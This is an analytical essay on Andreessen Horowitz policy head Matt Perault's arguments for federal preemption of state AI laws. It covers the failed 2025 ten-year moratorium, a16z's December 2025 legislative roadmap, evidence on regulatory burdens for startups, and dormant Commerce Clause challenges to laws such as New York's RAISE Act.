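# Matt Perault and Andreessen Horowitz on federal preemption of state AI laws

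## Who Matt Perault is, and what the 2025 moratorium would have done

Matt Perault is the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that funds technology startups, including AI companies. Since early 2025 he has argued that Congress should set the rules for how companies build AI models, while states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders. His argument is part of a US dispute over federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the first half of 2025, the dispute centered on a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed it in May, and the Senate rejected it on July 1.

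Perault was a director of public policy at Facebook, where he oversaw the company's policy work on AI and virtual reality, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet* (2022). He left in October 2019 to direct a new technology policy center at Duke University, and in April 2022 he launched the Center on Technology Policy at the University of North Carolina. The UNC center's funders included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Perault said on an a16z podcast that he started at the firm in November (2024).

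Perault and Jai Ramaswamy have argued that some state AI laws may already violate the Constitution. Ramaswamy is a16z's chief legal and policy officer and runs its legal, compliance and government affairs work (CSIS, *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation*, 2026). Both men speak for an investor that profits when its startups do well. The firm says it represents "Little Tech", its term for startups and small developers as opposed to large technology companies.

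### Two ways to displace a state AI law

The first way is through Congress. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, a panel that Perault hosted, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem described the forms this can take. The simplest is express preemption, in which Congress passes a statute that bars states from having certain kinds of law. Conflict preemption arises when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law undermines the policy behind the federal one. Field preemption arises when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that it leaves states no room to regulate it.

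The moratorium was express preemption, but an unusual case of it, because the bill contained no federal AI standards to replace the state ones. In answer to a question from Perault, Kedem said that Congress needs some federal law in order to preempt state law, but not a matching one, so it could displace state transparency rules without passing a federal transparency rule. One precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Frazier and Thierer (2025) cite in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a briefing sympathetic to the proposal. In that act, Congress blocked certain state taxes on electronic commerce without putting a federal tax in their place.

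When Congress does write a standard, it also has to choose between a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a federal statute required every chatbot to tell users once per conversation that they are talking to a machine, and Vermont wanted the notice repeated every hour. If the federal rule were a floor, Vermont could enforce its stricter law, but if it were a ceiling, one notice per conversation would be enough in every state. With some exceptions, the moratorium amounted to a ceiling that would have blocked state requirements without setting any federal ones.

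The second way is through the courts. The dormant Commerce Clause is a court-made rule that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. A judge can strike down a state AI law that breaks this rule. When Farlow looked at the question in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, in the months after the Senate vote, no court had yet taken up such a challenge to the state AI laws under discussion. A lawsuit tests one law at a time, whereas a moratorium suspends the laws of fifty states on the day the president signs it.

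States already had many AI laws for the moratorium to suspend. In 2024 Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act against unauthorized AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness, Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination, and Utah and Illinois passed the disclosure and hiring laws discussed below. Frazier and Thierer count more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. By July nearly 100 state AI laws were in force, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 200 or more laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025), but its count included "automation-related" laws, such as rules for self-driving cars.

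Congress had done much less. In the two years to February 2025, it considered 158 bills that mentioned AI but passed no comprehensive AI law, according to a Brennan Center count cited in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is narrow. It requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones.

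### What the House passed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the first text of the moratorium on May 11, 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). It was a few paragraphs in H.R. 1, the tax and spending package called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, next to a $500 million appropriation for AI and other new technology at the Department of Commerce.

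For ten years after enactment, the version of the moratorium that the U.S. House of Representatives passed would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." Existing laws would have stayed on the books, and states could still have passed new ones.

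The definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that materially influenced or replaced a human decision by producing "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation." An ordinary regression used to produce credit scores would seem to qualify.

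Under the exceptions, states could keep laws whose primary purpose and effect was to clear the way for AI, for instance by speeding up permits. They could charge reasonable, cost-based fees if they also charged them for comparable non-AI systems. They could also enforce any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. The committee added this last exception, along with the words about interstate commerce, shortly before the floor vote. A committee spokesperson told the privacy association IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

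The most important exception was for generally applicable laws. A state could not impose on AI any "design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement" unless federal law imposed it or a generally applicable law imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions. Under this exception, a state had to treat an AI product as it treated non-AI products that do the same job.

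The House passed H.R. 1 on the morning of May 22 by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) shows two Republicans and all 212 voting Democrats against. The vote is poor evidence of what the House thought about state AI laws, since members were voting on the whole package, and taxes and spending got most of the attention. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium, but her effort failed in the Rules Committee, so the full House never voted on it.

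### Three state laws under the House text

Under the 2025 moratorium, which of these could a state still have enforced: an ordinary fraud statute, a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are chatbots, or a requirement to audit hiring software for bias?

The fraud statute would almost certainly have survived the moratorium, because it forbids deceiving customers for money whether or not the deceiver uses AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the moratorium, said at a hearing the day before the vote that if a state's law on fraudulent and deceptive practices does not target AI specifically, "the states will be free to do that." Where fraud is a crime, the moratorium's exception for criminal penalties would also have protected the statute.

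The bill, however, joins its conditions about clearing the way for AI, equal treatment and fees with the word "and." Read literally, a law must meet all of them to be exempt, and no fraud statute has the primary purpose of helping companies deploy AI. Frazier and Thierer treat the conditions as separate exceptions. A court would probably have done the same, because on the literal reading the language about generally applicable laws would have almost no effect. A court could also have held that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI.

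The moratorium would likely have voided Utah's chatbot disclosure law, which requires disclosure in certain circumstances when consumers deal with generative AI. Haykel (2025) rated the law "likely" to be void in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a review of a sample of enacted state laws for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The duty exists only because the product is AI, so no comparable non-AI system is under the same duty. Utah could have saved the law by extending it to every automated agent, including scripted phone menus, or by attaching a criminal penalty. The criminal penalty option looks like a loophole that the drafters did not intend, but the text seems to allow it.

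The moratorium would have voided the audit duty too, and that duty would have been harder to defend. An audit is a performance or documentation requirement, and software that ranks job applicants is almost by definition an automated decision system. The closest law in Haykel's sample is an Illinois amendment that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to notify workers when they use it. Haykel rates that amendment "likely" void too. Illinois's older, general ban on discrimination in hiring would have survived, so a rejected applicant could still have sued over a biased result, but the state could no longer have made employers check for bias beforehand.

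Frazier and Thierer advise states to avoid the problem by writing technology-neutral laws, such as anti-discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending." I doubt this would have worked. Automated decision systems are one of the three things the moratorium covered, so a rule for all of them would still apply only to covered systems. To pass the equal-treatment test, the rule would also have had to apply to something outside the definition, such as a paper scorecard.

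The two readings of the bill differ most clearly on privacy law. Frazier and Thierer expected general privacy statutes to survive. Haykel listed the Texas privacy act as "possibly" void because one of its provisions lets people opt out of profiling by "solely automated processing," which is hard to describe without describing an automated decision system. Haykel thought laws on a state's own use of AI, such as New Hampshire's limits on its agencies, were mostly safe because they do not concern interstate commerce.

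The Utah and Illinois laws both govern what businesses do with AI, not how developers train models. The House text would have suspended them, along with any bills aimed at developers that became law, such as New York's RAISE Act. It therefore did not follow Perault's distinction between regulating use and regulating development. In February he had told Marketplace that states should address harmful uses by enforcing consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust law, and by adding new consumer protection law if necessary. The moratorium would have allowed that enforcement but ruled out much of the new law, at least for states that wanted to write rules specifically about AI.

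### The Senate's versions and the 99 to 1 vote

H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, so the Senate could pass it with a simple majority rather than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if they do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. A ban on enforcing state laws, on its own, was clearly open to challenge under that rule.

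The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the moratorium as a condition of federal funding. Its June 5 text offered $500 million for AI infrastructure through BEAD, the federal broadband expansion program, but only to states that paused their AI rules, Roll Call (2025) reported. Its scope was much the same as the House bill's, but it dropped the exception for criminal penalties. A redraft later in June tied the condition more closely to the broadband funds and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause." Axios (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, had approved the redraft.

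The amount of money at stake remained unclear to the end. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, concluded that the plain text most likely put all of BEAD's existing $42.45 billion at risk, not just the new $500 million. Cruz denied this, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was still insisting on June 30 that the full amount was at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

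Arnold and Bullock also doubted that the provision was only a funding condition. Its text, "no eligible entity … may enforce," is phrased as a prohibition, and courts have let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. On that reading, an AI company could have sued to stop a participating state from enforcing its law, whatever the Commerce Department did about the grant. The Senate version would then have worked much like the House one for those states.

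The last attempt to save the moratorium was a deal between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect the ELVIS Act. Their June 29 text cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It listed laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, likeness and voice as examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep, as long as such laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

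That condition probably cancelled the exemption. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in a second commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, that a comma separates the phrase from the list before it, which suggests that the phrase qualifies every item. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, which fits the word "disproportionate" fairly well. Arnold and Bullock acknowledged that other readings were possible but expected litigation either way.

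Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of June 30, telling MeriTalk that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." Cruz withdrew the compromise. Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment whose entire operative text was "Strike section 40012," and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the log in the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). The Senate passed H.R. 1 around noon, 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4 without the moratorium.

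Fewer senators opposed preemption than the 99 who voted to strike the moratorium. Cruz, its chief advocate, voted to strike it after the deal collapsed. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against striking it and later opposed the whole bill. Blackburn wanted federal law to come first, saying states should keep their power "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work together on a new federal framework for AI.

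## Perault and a16z's case for federal rules on AI development

Perault made his case for federal rules three months before the House committee released its moratorium. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025), posted on February 4, he argued that Congress should govern how companies design and build AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and some policymakers were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment."

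Perault starts from the premise that AI models serve one national market. A messaging company could hardly offer one product in Florida and another in California, or change a Pennsylvania user's app each time she drove into Ohio. He says Congress has dealt with such markets before, citing telecommunications, which it put under a federal framework in the 1930s and again in 1996. That example supports a federal framework better than it supports the moratorium, because the Communications Act of 1934 created a federal regulator with its own rules and left states some authority over service within their borders.

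Perault adds that if even a handful of states adopt different rules for models, companies may struggle to offer products across state lines, and development may slow. This is a forecast, and he names no company that had delayed a model because of state law. Few such laws were in force in February 2025. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, and Colorado's AI law had not taken effect.

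Laws can also differ without contradicting each other. In *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* (Obsolete, June 2025), a reporter asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state AI laws with incompatible requirements. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank where Perault is a fellow, pointed to 57 definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of a true conflict. Companies usually follow the strictest rule that applies to them, which costs money and gives the strictest state influence over the whole country. The complaint about a patchwork therefore has some merit even if no two laws conflict.

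Perault argues that startups would suffer most. A large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can spare engineers to adapt a product to a new state law. A startup may have no lawyer and would have to pull engineers away from building its product. He also argues that if American developers fall behind, users will get their AI from other countries, including China. He wrote that DeepSeek made this risk "our current reality."

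DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could compete, but not that state regulation in the US helped it do so, because hardly any US state rules on building models were in force when R1 came out. China also regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, as Obsolete points out, so strict rules and fast progress can evidently coexist.

### What Congress would govern and what states would keep

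Perault would have Congress regulate the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models, as well as liability for content and intellectual property in AI products. The Federal Trade Commission would lead enforcement. States would enforce their existing consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and antitrust laws against people who misuse AI. They would also continue to regulate business registration and insurance, and they could run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under modified rules for a short time.

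"Performance" is an awkward word in this list because a rule that hiring software must not reject women at a higher rate than men concerns both how the software performs and how an employer uses it. Perault did not say who would write such a rule.

He had explained the principle behind the division a week earlier, in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). No single law governs how companies build computers, he wrote, but the law punishes people who use them to commit crimes. Congress regulated what people did with email and the web, not the underlying protocols. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the hammer's maker.

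The hammer analogy is convenient, but it works only for someone who already thinks that AI models are more like hammers than like aircraft. Governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, because a defect in any of them can kill people, and prosecution would come too late to help them.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Perault gave his most detailed example, Colorado's 2024 AI law, on an a16z podcast in September 2025. He said the law requires a company to decide whether its use of AI is high-risk and, if it is, to carry out impact assessments and sometimes audits to anticipate bias. He thought a startup without a lawyer would struggle even to make that decision, and he doubted that the paperwork would remove much bias.

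He preferred an alternative that Colorado legislators had considered at a special session that summer. It would have explicitly made it illegal to use AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination statute, and the attorney general could have enforced it. He said this approach "goes straight at" discrimination.

But Perault himself says existing law makes no exception for AI, so the alternative would mostly have removed doubt about conduct that was already illegal. The harder problem is finding the discrimination. In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded before the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Perault said a summer at the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had taught him how much work it takes to build a case. He expected that violations involving AI would not always be obvious. An investigator would want records such as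 impact assessments, but Perault would instead give enforcement agencies more staff, money and technical training. That might work, but rejected applicants rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain.

The example also shows that "regulate use, not development" combines two separate preferences, one for regulating applications rather than models and another for penalizing harm afterward rather than imposing duties to prevent it. Perault himself says Colorado's law depends on whether a company's *use* of AI is high-risk, so his main objection must be to the preventive duties. Someone could share that objection and still think Colorado should make the choice. Under his division of labor, rules on how employers use hiring software would seem to be for the state to decide.

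### The objection that penalties come too late

A law that only punishes harmful use acts only after someone has been harmed. Perault said on the a16z podcast that he understood this worry, but "that is how our legal system is designed." He compared preventive rules to surveillance that predicts who will commit a crime and acts against them first. The comparison is poor because American law imposes many preventive duties without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, such as requiring airlines to inspect their planes.

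Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution* and shares much of a16z's optimism about technology, raised a stronger version of the objection. He said that some harms are irreversible, and that if a laboratory leak had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, a fine afterwards would have been useless. He worried that an AI developer could lose control of a powerful system before releasing it.

Perault replied that society gives biologists wide latitude, even after COVID, because dangerous research can also lead to cures. He said AI development is "just science. It's math." He added that he did not know the law on biological research. Federal law requires laboratories to register before they handle the most dangerous pathogens, so the comparison does little to support his argument.

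Perault's argument about the remedy, published safety plans, was stronger. A company can publish a plan and still have accidents, and he thought it conceivable that such plans would prevent very few of them. Labenz agreed that the plans offered weak protection and valued them mainly as a way to avoid "flying blind." Neither had data on how many incidents the plans prevent.

Perault accepts that existing law may not always be enough. When the a16z podcast's host asked whether future breakthroughs might change his mind, he said it was conceivable. He called existing law "a good place to start" but added, "It's probably not where we end." He would add new rules for marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it.

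This narrows the disagreement to evidence and timing, but the companies that build the models hold much of the evidence about marginal risk. Labenz cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expected the gap between the companies' internal and public models to grow. Labenz asked whether Perault would at least support a duty to disclose what the internal models can do. Perault answered that many transparency mandates probably violate the First Amendment and would not help consumers. His answer was about consumers, but Labenz was asking what the public and the government need to know.

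### Perault's words and the firm's lobbying on the moratorium

In the February 2025 post, Perault presented a moratorium on state regulation as an option that a bipartisan House task force had discussed. He wrote that it "could" help establish a national approach while the technology was young, and that states could regulate later, "once an initial learning period is complete." He did not say how long the moratorium should last or propose legislative text.

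In March he signed *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (2025) with Ramaswamy and Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs. They repeated his division of responsibilities between Congress and the states. The firm's full submission to the White House called for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development," according to Obsolete. This was much narrower than what the House passed two months later.

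In his interview with Labenz, Perault said that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium even though it would have stopped him from enforcing his own state's law. Perault cited this as a sign that lawmakers were having second thoughts about broad AI laws. A spokesman for Polis confirmed the governor's support in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Perault did not say whether he supported the House text himself.

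McCune made most of the later comments on the Senate vote. On the September 2025 podcast, he said critics had misread the moratorium as a ten-year ban on all state law, a policy he was "not sure" the firm would fully agree with. He blamed the defeat partly on supporters who were "not organized well enough." In April 2026, in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, he said the attempt was ultimately the right thing to do, though he thought it would have brought only a temporary reprieve.

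In the same conversation, Perault defended the moratorium's exception for generally applicable laws, which he said left states a lot of room. But he also said a16z's view was "not exactly in line with the moratorium," because the firm would let states target AI harms specifically. His example was a fraud statute written just for AI.

The House text would have blocked that kind of law. A civil fraud statute aimed only at AI would have failed the text's equal-treatment test, although Perault's proposal left such laws to the states. In California alone, the moratorium would have blocked more than 20 laws signed the year before, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025).

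There is good evidence that Andreessen Horowitz wanted the moratorium anyway. In June 2025 it was a top priority for the firm and for Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had shared posts in favor of it. The evidence that the firm came up with the idea is thin. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision came from a16z and not from the big technology companies. But a political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents described it as a coordinated effort by several companies, and Obsolete traces the idea to a 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer, then writing for the R Street Institute.

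### The December 2025 roadmap

After a federal bill that contained no federal rules failed, a16z proposed some in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI regulation, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Congress was likely to take the proposal seriously. By February 2026, White House officials and senior Republican aides weighing AI policy regularly called a16z before anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

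The roadmap has nine pillars. The first five are to punish harmful uses of AI, protect children, guard against catastrophic cyber and national security risks, set a national standard for model transparency, and divide authority between Congress and the states. The other four concern workers and students, infrastructure, research, and the government's own use of AI.

Under the transparency standard, developers of base models, on which other companies build products, would have to disclose:

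- who built the model
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or license

Less powerful models would be exempt, and no developer would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The firm compares the list to a nutrition label. Perault had given Labenz the example of a user who knows when a model's training data ends and so will not trust its answer about the score of last night's basketball game.

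Nothing on the list covers a model's dangers. A customer would learn which languages a model supports, but not whether its developer had checked if it could help someone make a biological weapon, or what the check found. Perault's reason is that courts are wary of laws that force companies to make controversial or speculative statements. That is a fair point about forecasts of long-run harm, but it is less persuasive about the results of tests a developer has already run.

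a16z asks Congress to "expressly" establish federal leadership over AI development, with safe harbors for state laws on AI use and for tort claims, which are lawsuits over injuries. States could enforce their criminal and civil laws on matters such as consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health. They might also take the lead in insurance and education. The firm does not use the word "preemption" here, but a safe harbor for laws on use makes sense only if federal law could override state laws on development. If Congress adopted the roadmap as a ceiling on what states can require, the list of model facts could replace state requirements for safety plans.

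The roadmap goes further than the February post. It would expressly let states regulate AI use, whereas Perault had mostly spoken of enforcing existing law, and it drops the learning period. It would also have a federal office test what AI can do in areas such as chemical and biological attacks and evading human control. This partly answers Labenz's worry about proceeding without enough information, although a16z does not say that developers would have to submit their models for testing.

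The largest change concerns children. Those under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. When providers know that a user is between 13 and 17, they would have to offer parental controls and disclose that the system is not human. They would also need protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties are meant to prevent harm and affect how a company designs its product, so a16z accepts for children the kind of rule that Perault criticized in Colorado.

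### Whether state AI laws hurt startups most

There is good evidence that regulation can burden small firms more than large ones. Much of it concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. University of Colorado Boulder's *How privacy rules meant to protect consumers may hurt small businesses* (2025) describes a review of dozens of papers on privacy rules, which concluded that small businesses are hurt most.

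Tech Monitor reported that after the GDPR, profits fell by about 12% at small IT firms and by 4.6% at large ones, but the estimates changed a good deal between versions of the underlying research. In the working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared firms before and after 2018 across industries that sell different shares of their output to the EU. They estimated that profits fell by 8% on average and by almost twice that at small technology companies. They found no statistically significant effect for large IT providers.

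The peer-reviewed version, Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), is more modest. It excludes EU companies, counts only sales to consumers, and estimates a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits that tapered off after a year. Frey and Presidente still concluded that smaller companies bore the main burden, but they did not necessarily read the link as causal. Their data also over-represent large, old firms and include only companies with patents, so they offer little evidence about five-person startups.

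The GDPR is also an odd precedent for an argument against a patchwork of state laws, since it is one law for the whole European Union. The studies suggest that a demanding rule can hurt small firms even when it is uniform, but they do not measure the extra cost of complying with fifty different rules.

Mert Demirer, an economist who has studied the GDPR, told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms by size where possible. The two best-known state laws on AI development do this. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, and a typical startup has none.

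New York's RAISE bill originally used a different test, based on whether a developer had spent $100 million on training. Perault objected that this would catch startups. A technical colleague had told him that every model costs $100 million to build, and he read the bill as allowing the cost of several cheaper models to add up to the limit. He preferred a revenue test, because revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply. a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, with agreed amendments that adopted California's revenue test and brought the bill close to that state's law.

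The revenue test largely answers Perault's objection about compliance costs. He also objects to concentration. He told Labenz that when lawmakers assure him a bill covers only five or ten companies, that is "the thing we fear most," because it means they accept a market in which only a few companies build the most advanced models. But a startup can now build such a model without taking on the main duties until its revenue reaches half a billion dollars a year, when it can afford lawyers.

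State laws could still indirectly affect the startups they exempt. Many startups build on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and which Ramaswamy and colleagues value for lowering barriers to entry. If a law made a large developer less willing to release an open model, startups that depend on the model would lose out. This concern is reasonable for laws that make developers strictly liable for whatever others do with their models, but it applies less to SB 53, which requires published plans and incident reports and does not forbid open release.

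The Little Tech argument is more convincing for laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, not just a few giant developers. In April 2026 Perault told a16z's audience that one of the firm's portfolio companies had not noticed a bill in a large state that would have essentially put it out of business. He named neither the company nor the bill, so nobody can check the story, but it is easy to believe of a small firm with no legal staff. But laws like Colorado's mostly govern how AI is used, so a federal statute that displaced only state rules on development would leave them in place, along with their costs to startups.

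## The argument that some state AI laws are already unconstitutional

On September 2, 2025, two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state AI laws might be unconstitutional even without an act of Congress, which the moratorium had required. In their view, Congress's inaction does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. They wrote that New York's RAISE Act, California's AB 1018 and Colorado's SB 205 raise concerns under the dormant Commerce Clause, though they did not call any law void. They argued that laws against harmful uses of AI within a state's borders would be less vulnerable to such a challenge.

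Judges have drawn three limits from the clause. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to help its own. It may not impose a law that burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state's residents. And it may not control conduct wholly outside its borders (the rule against extraterritoriality).

The ban on discrimination is the strongest limit. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), courts generally strike down a law that clearly discriminates unless the state shows that it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable nondiscriminatory rule would serve that purpose. Perault and Ramaswamy make little use of this limit because few AI bills explicitly treat out-of-state developers worse. They speculate that some laws could protect large in-state companies, but they give no example, and the charge would be odd in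 California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters. Their case therefore depends on excessive burden and extraterritoriality, and the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of both arguments.

### Pike, Ross and the balancing test

The test for excessive burden comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, a company grew unusually good cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, and trucked them 31 miles to its packing sheds in Blythe, California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them before they left the state, so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000.

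The Court ruled for the company. It held that an evenhanded law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." Arizona's interest in advertising its melons could not justify making the company build a packing plant it didn't need.

*Pike* is an awkward precedent for AI developers. Arizona was forcing a company to move work into the state, a kind of burden the Court had long treated as nearly illegal in itself. The RAISE Act does not require companies to move work to New York. The Court also noted that the case did not involve safety legislation, a field where it had long accepted local regulation.

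The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the in-state sale of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on out-of-state farmers. The producers estimated that compliance would raise farm-level production costs by 9.2% and require $290 million to $348 million in new capital.

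The producers lost without a trial, but the justices disagreed about why. They split on whether the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and on whether a court could weigh that burden against Proposition 12's moral and health benefits.

| Justices | Substantial burden alleged? | Could a court weigh it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
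| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

For their case to continue, the producers needed five justices to answer yes to both questions, and they got four. Six justices thought courts could do this kind of balancing, so *Pike* remained in force.

Perault and Ramaswamy get two of these details wrong. They write that a majority found the burden insufficient, when only four justices did and five thought it could be substantial. They also write that the four dissenters would have invalidated the California law, when they would only have sent the case back to the lower court. The first error understates Perault and Ramaswamy's argument, though Justice Kavanaugh, one of the dissenters, described the four-justice opinion on burden as the controlling precedent.

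The four justices based that opinion on the choices the pork producers had. The producers could give all their pigs more space, separate the pork bound for California from the rest, or leave the California market. They could also pass at least some of the cost on to consumers. The justices reasoned that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not any company's preferred way of operating in it. Perault and Ramaswamy build much of their argument on this passage because they think AI developers lack the choices the pork producers had.

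Part of Justice Gorsuch's opinion, which Thomas and Barrett joined, is awkward for an industry that had just lost in the Senate. He wrote that if pig farming really needs one national rule, the producers are free to ask Congress for it. He also wondered, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinions, whether they had sued only because they thought a handful of judges would be easier to persuade than a majority of elected representatives.

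### Extraterritoriality after Ross

The producers had also asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere in practice, but all nine justices refused. Gorsuch pointed out that many state laws, perhaps most, influence what people do in other states. He read the older cases that seemed to support such a rule as cases about protectionism, in which states had tied local prices for milk, beer or liquor to prices elsewhere.

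In a footnote that xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes, he left one opening for challenges to a small group of laws, those that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions" by people with no connection to the state. A challenger to an AI law would want to show that the law belongs in this group.

Perault and Ramaswamy cite a recent successful challenge. By their account, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled in 2025 against a Minnesota law on the prices drug manufacturers charged wholesalers. The law applied whenever a Minnesota consumer eventually acquired the drug, so it controlled the price of sales made in other states.

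The ruling shows that courts can still apply the doctrine, but it gives little support to a challenge to the RAISE Act. Minnesota was setting the price of a sale between two companies outside the state, as in the old price cases, while the RAISE Act sets no prices. The Eighth Circuit's decisions also do not bind federal courts in New York, California or Colorado.

### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

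Perault and Ramaswamy distill the cases into five factors:

- whether a law's costs are clearly excessive next to its in-state benefits
- whether those costs relate to conduct entirely outside the state
- whether the law does non-economic harm, such as making products worse
- whether it disrupts the flow of commerce, as special equipment rules for trucks and trains would
- whether companies can limit their costs by leaving the state, separating production or raising prices

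When they wrote, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but the governor had not acted on it. The bill covered large models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state." Developers would have to adopt a safety and security protocol, describe their testing in detail, and set up safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm."

Suppose a company in Washington State spends $150 million training a model and earns $100 million a year. It offers a free chatbot and publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. It has no office in New York and has never signed a contract with anyone there. A New York startup downloads the weights and builds a product on them.

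Perault and Ramaswamy say the bill would cover the Washington company because its model is now deployed in New York. New York would then be regulating how engineers in Washington test their work. The state could answer that Proposition 12 affected how Iowa farmers house their animals. But California did so by regulating what merchants could sell in California, whereas RAISE would put duties directly on a company that never chose to do business in New York. The extraterritoriality argument is strongest in this case, and it would probably depend on whether a model running in New York connects its developer to the state.

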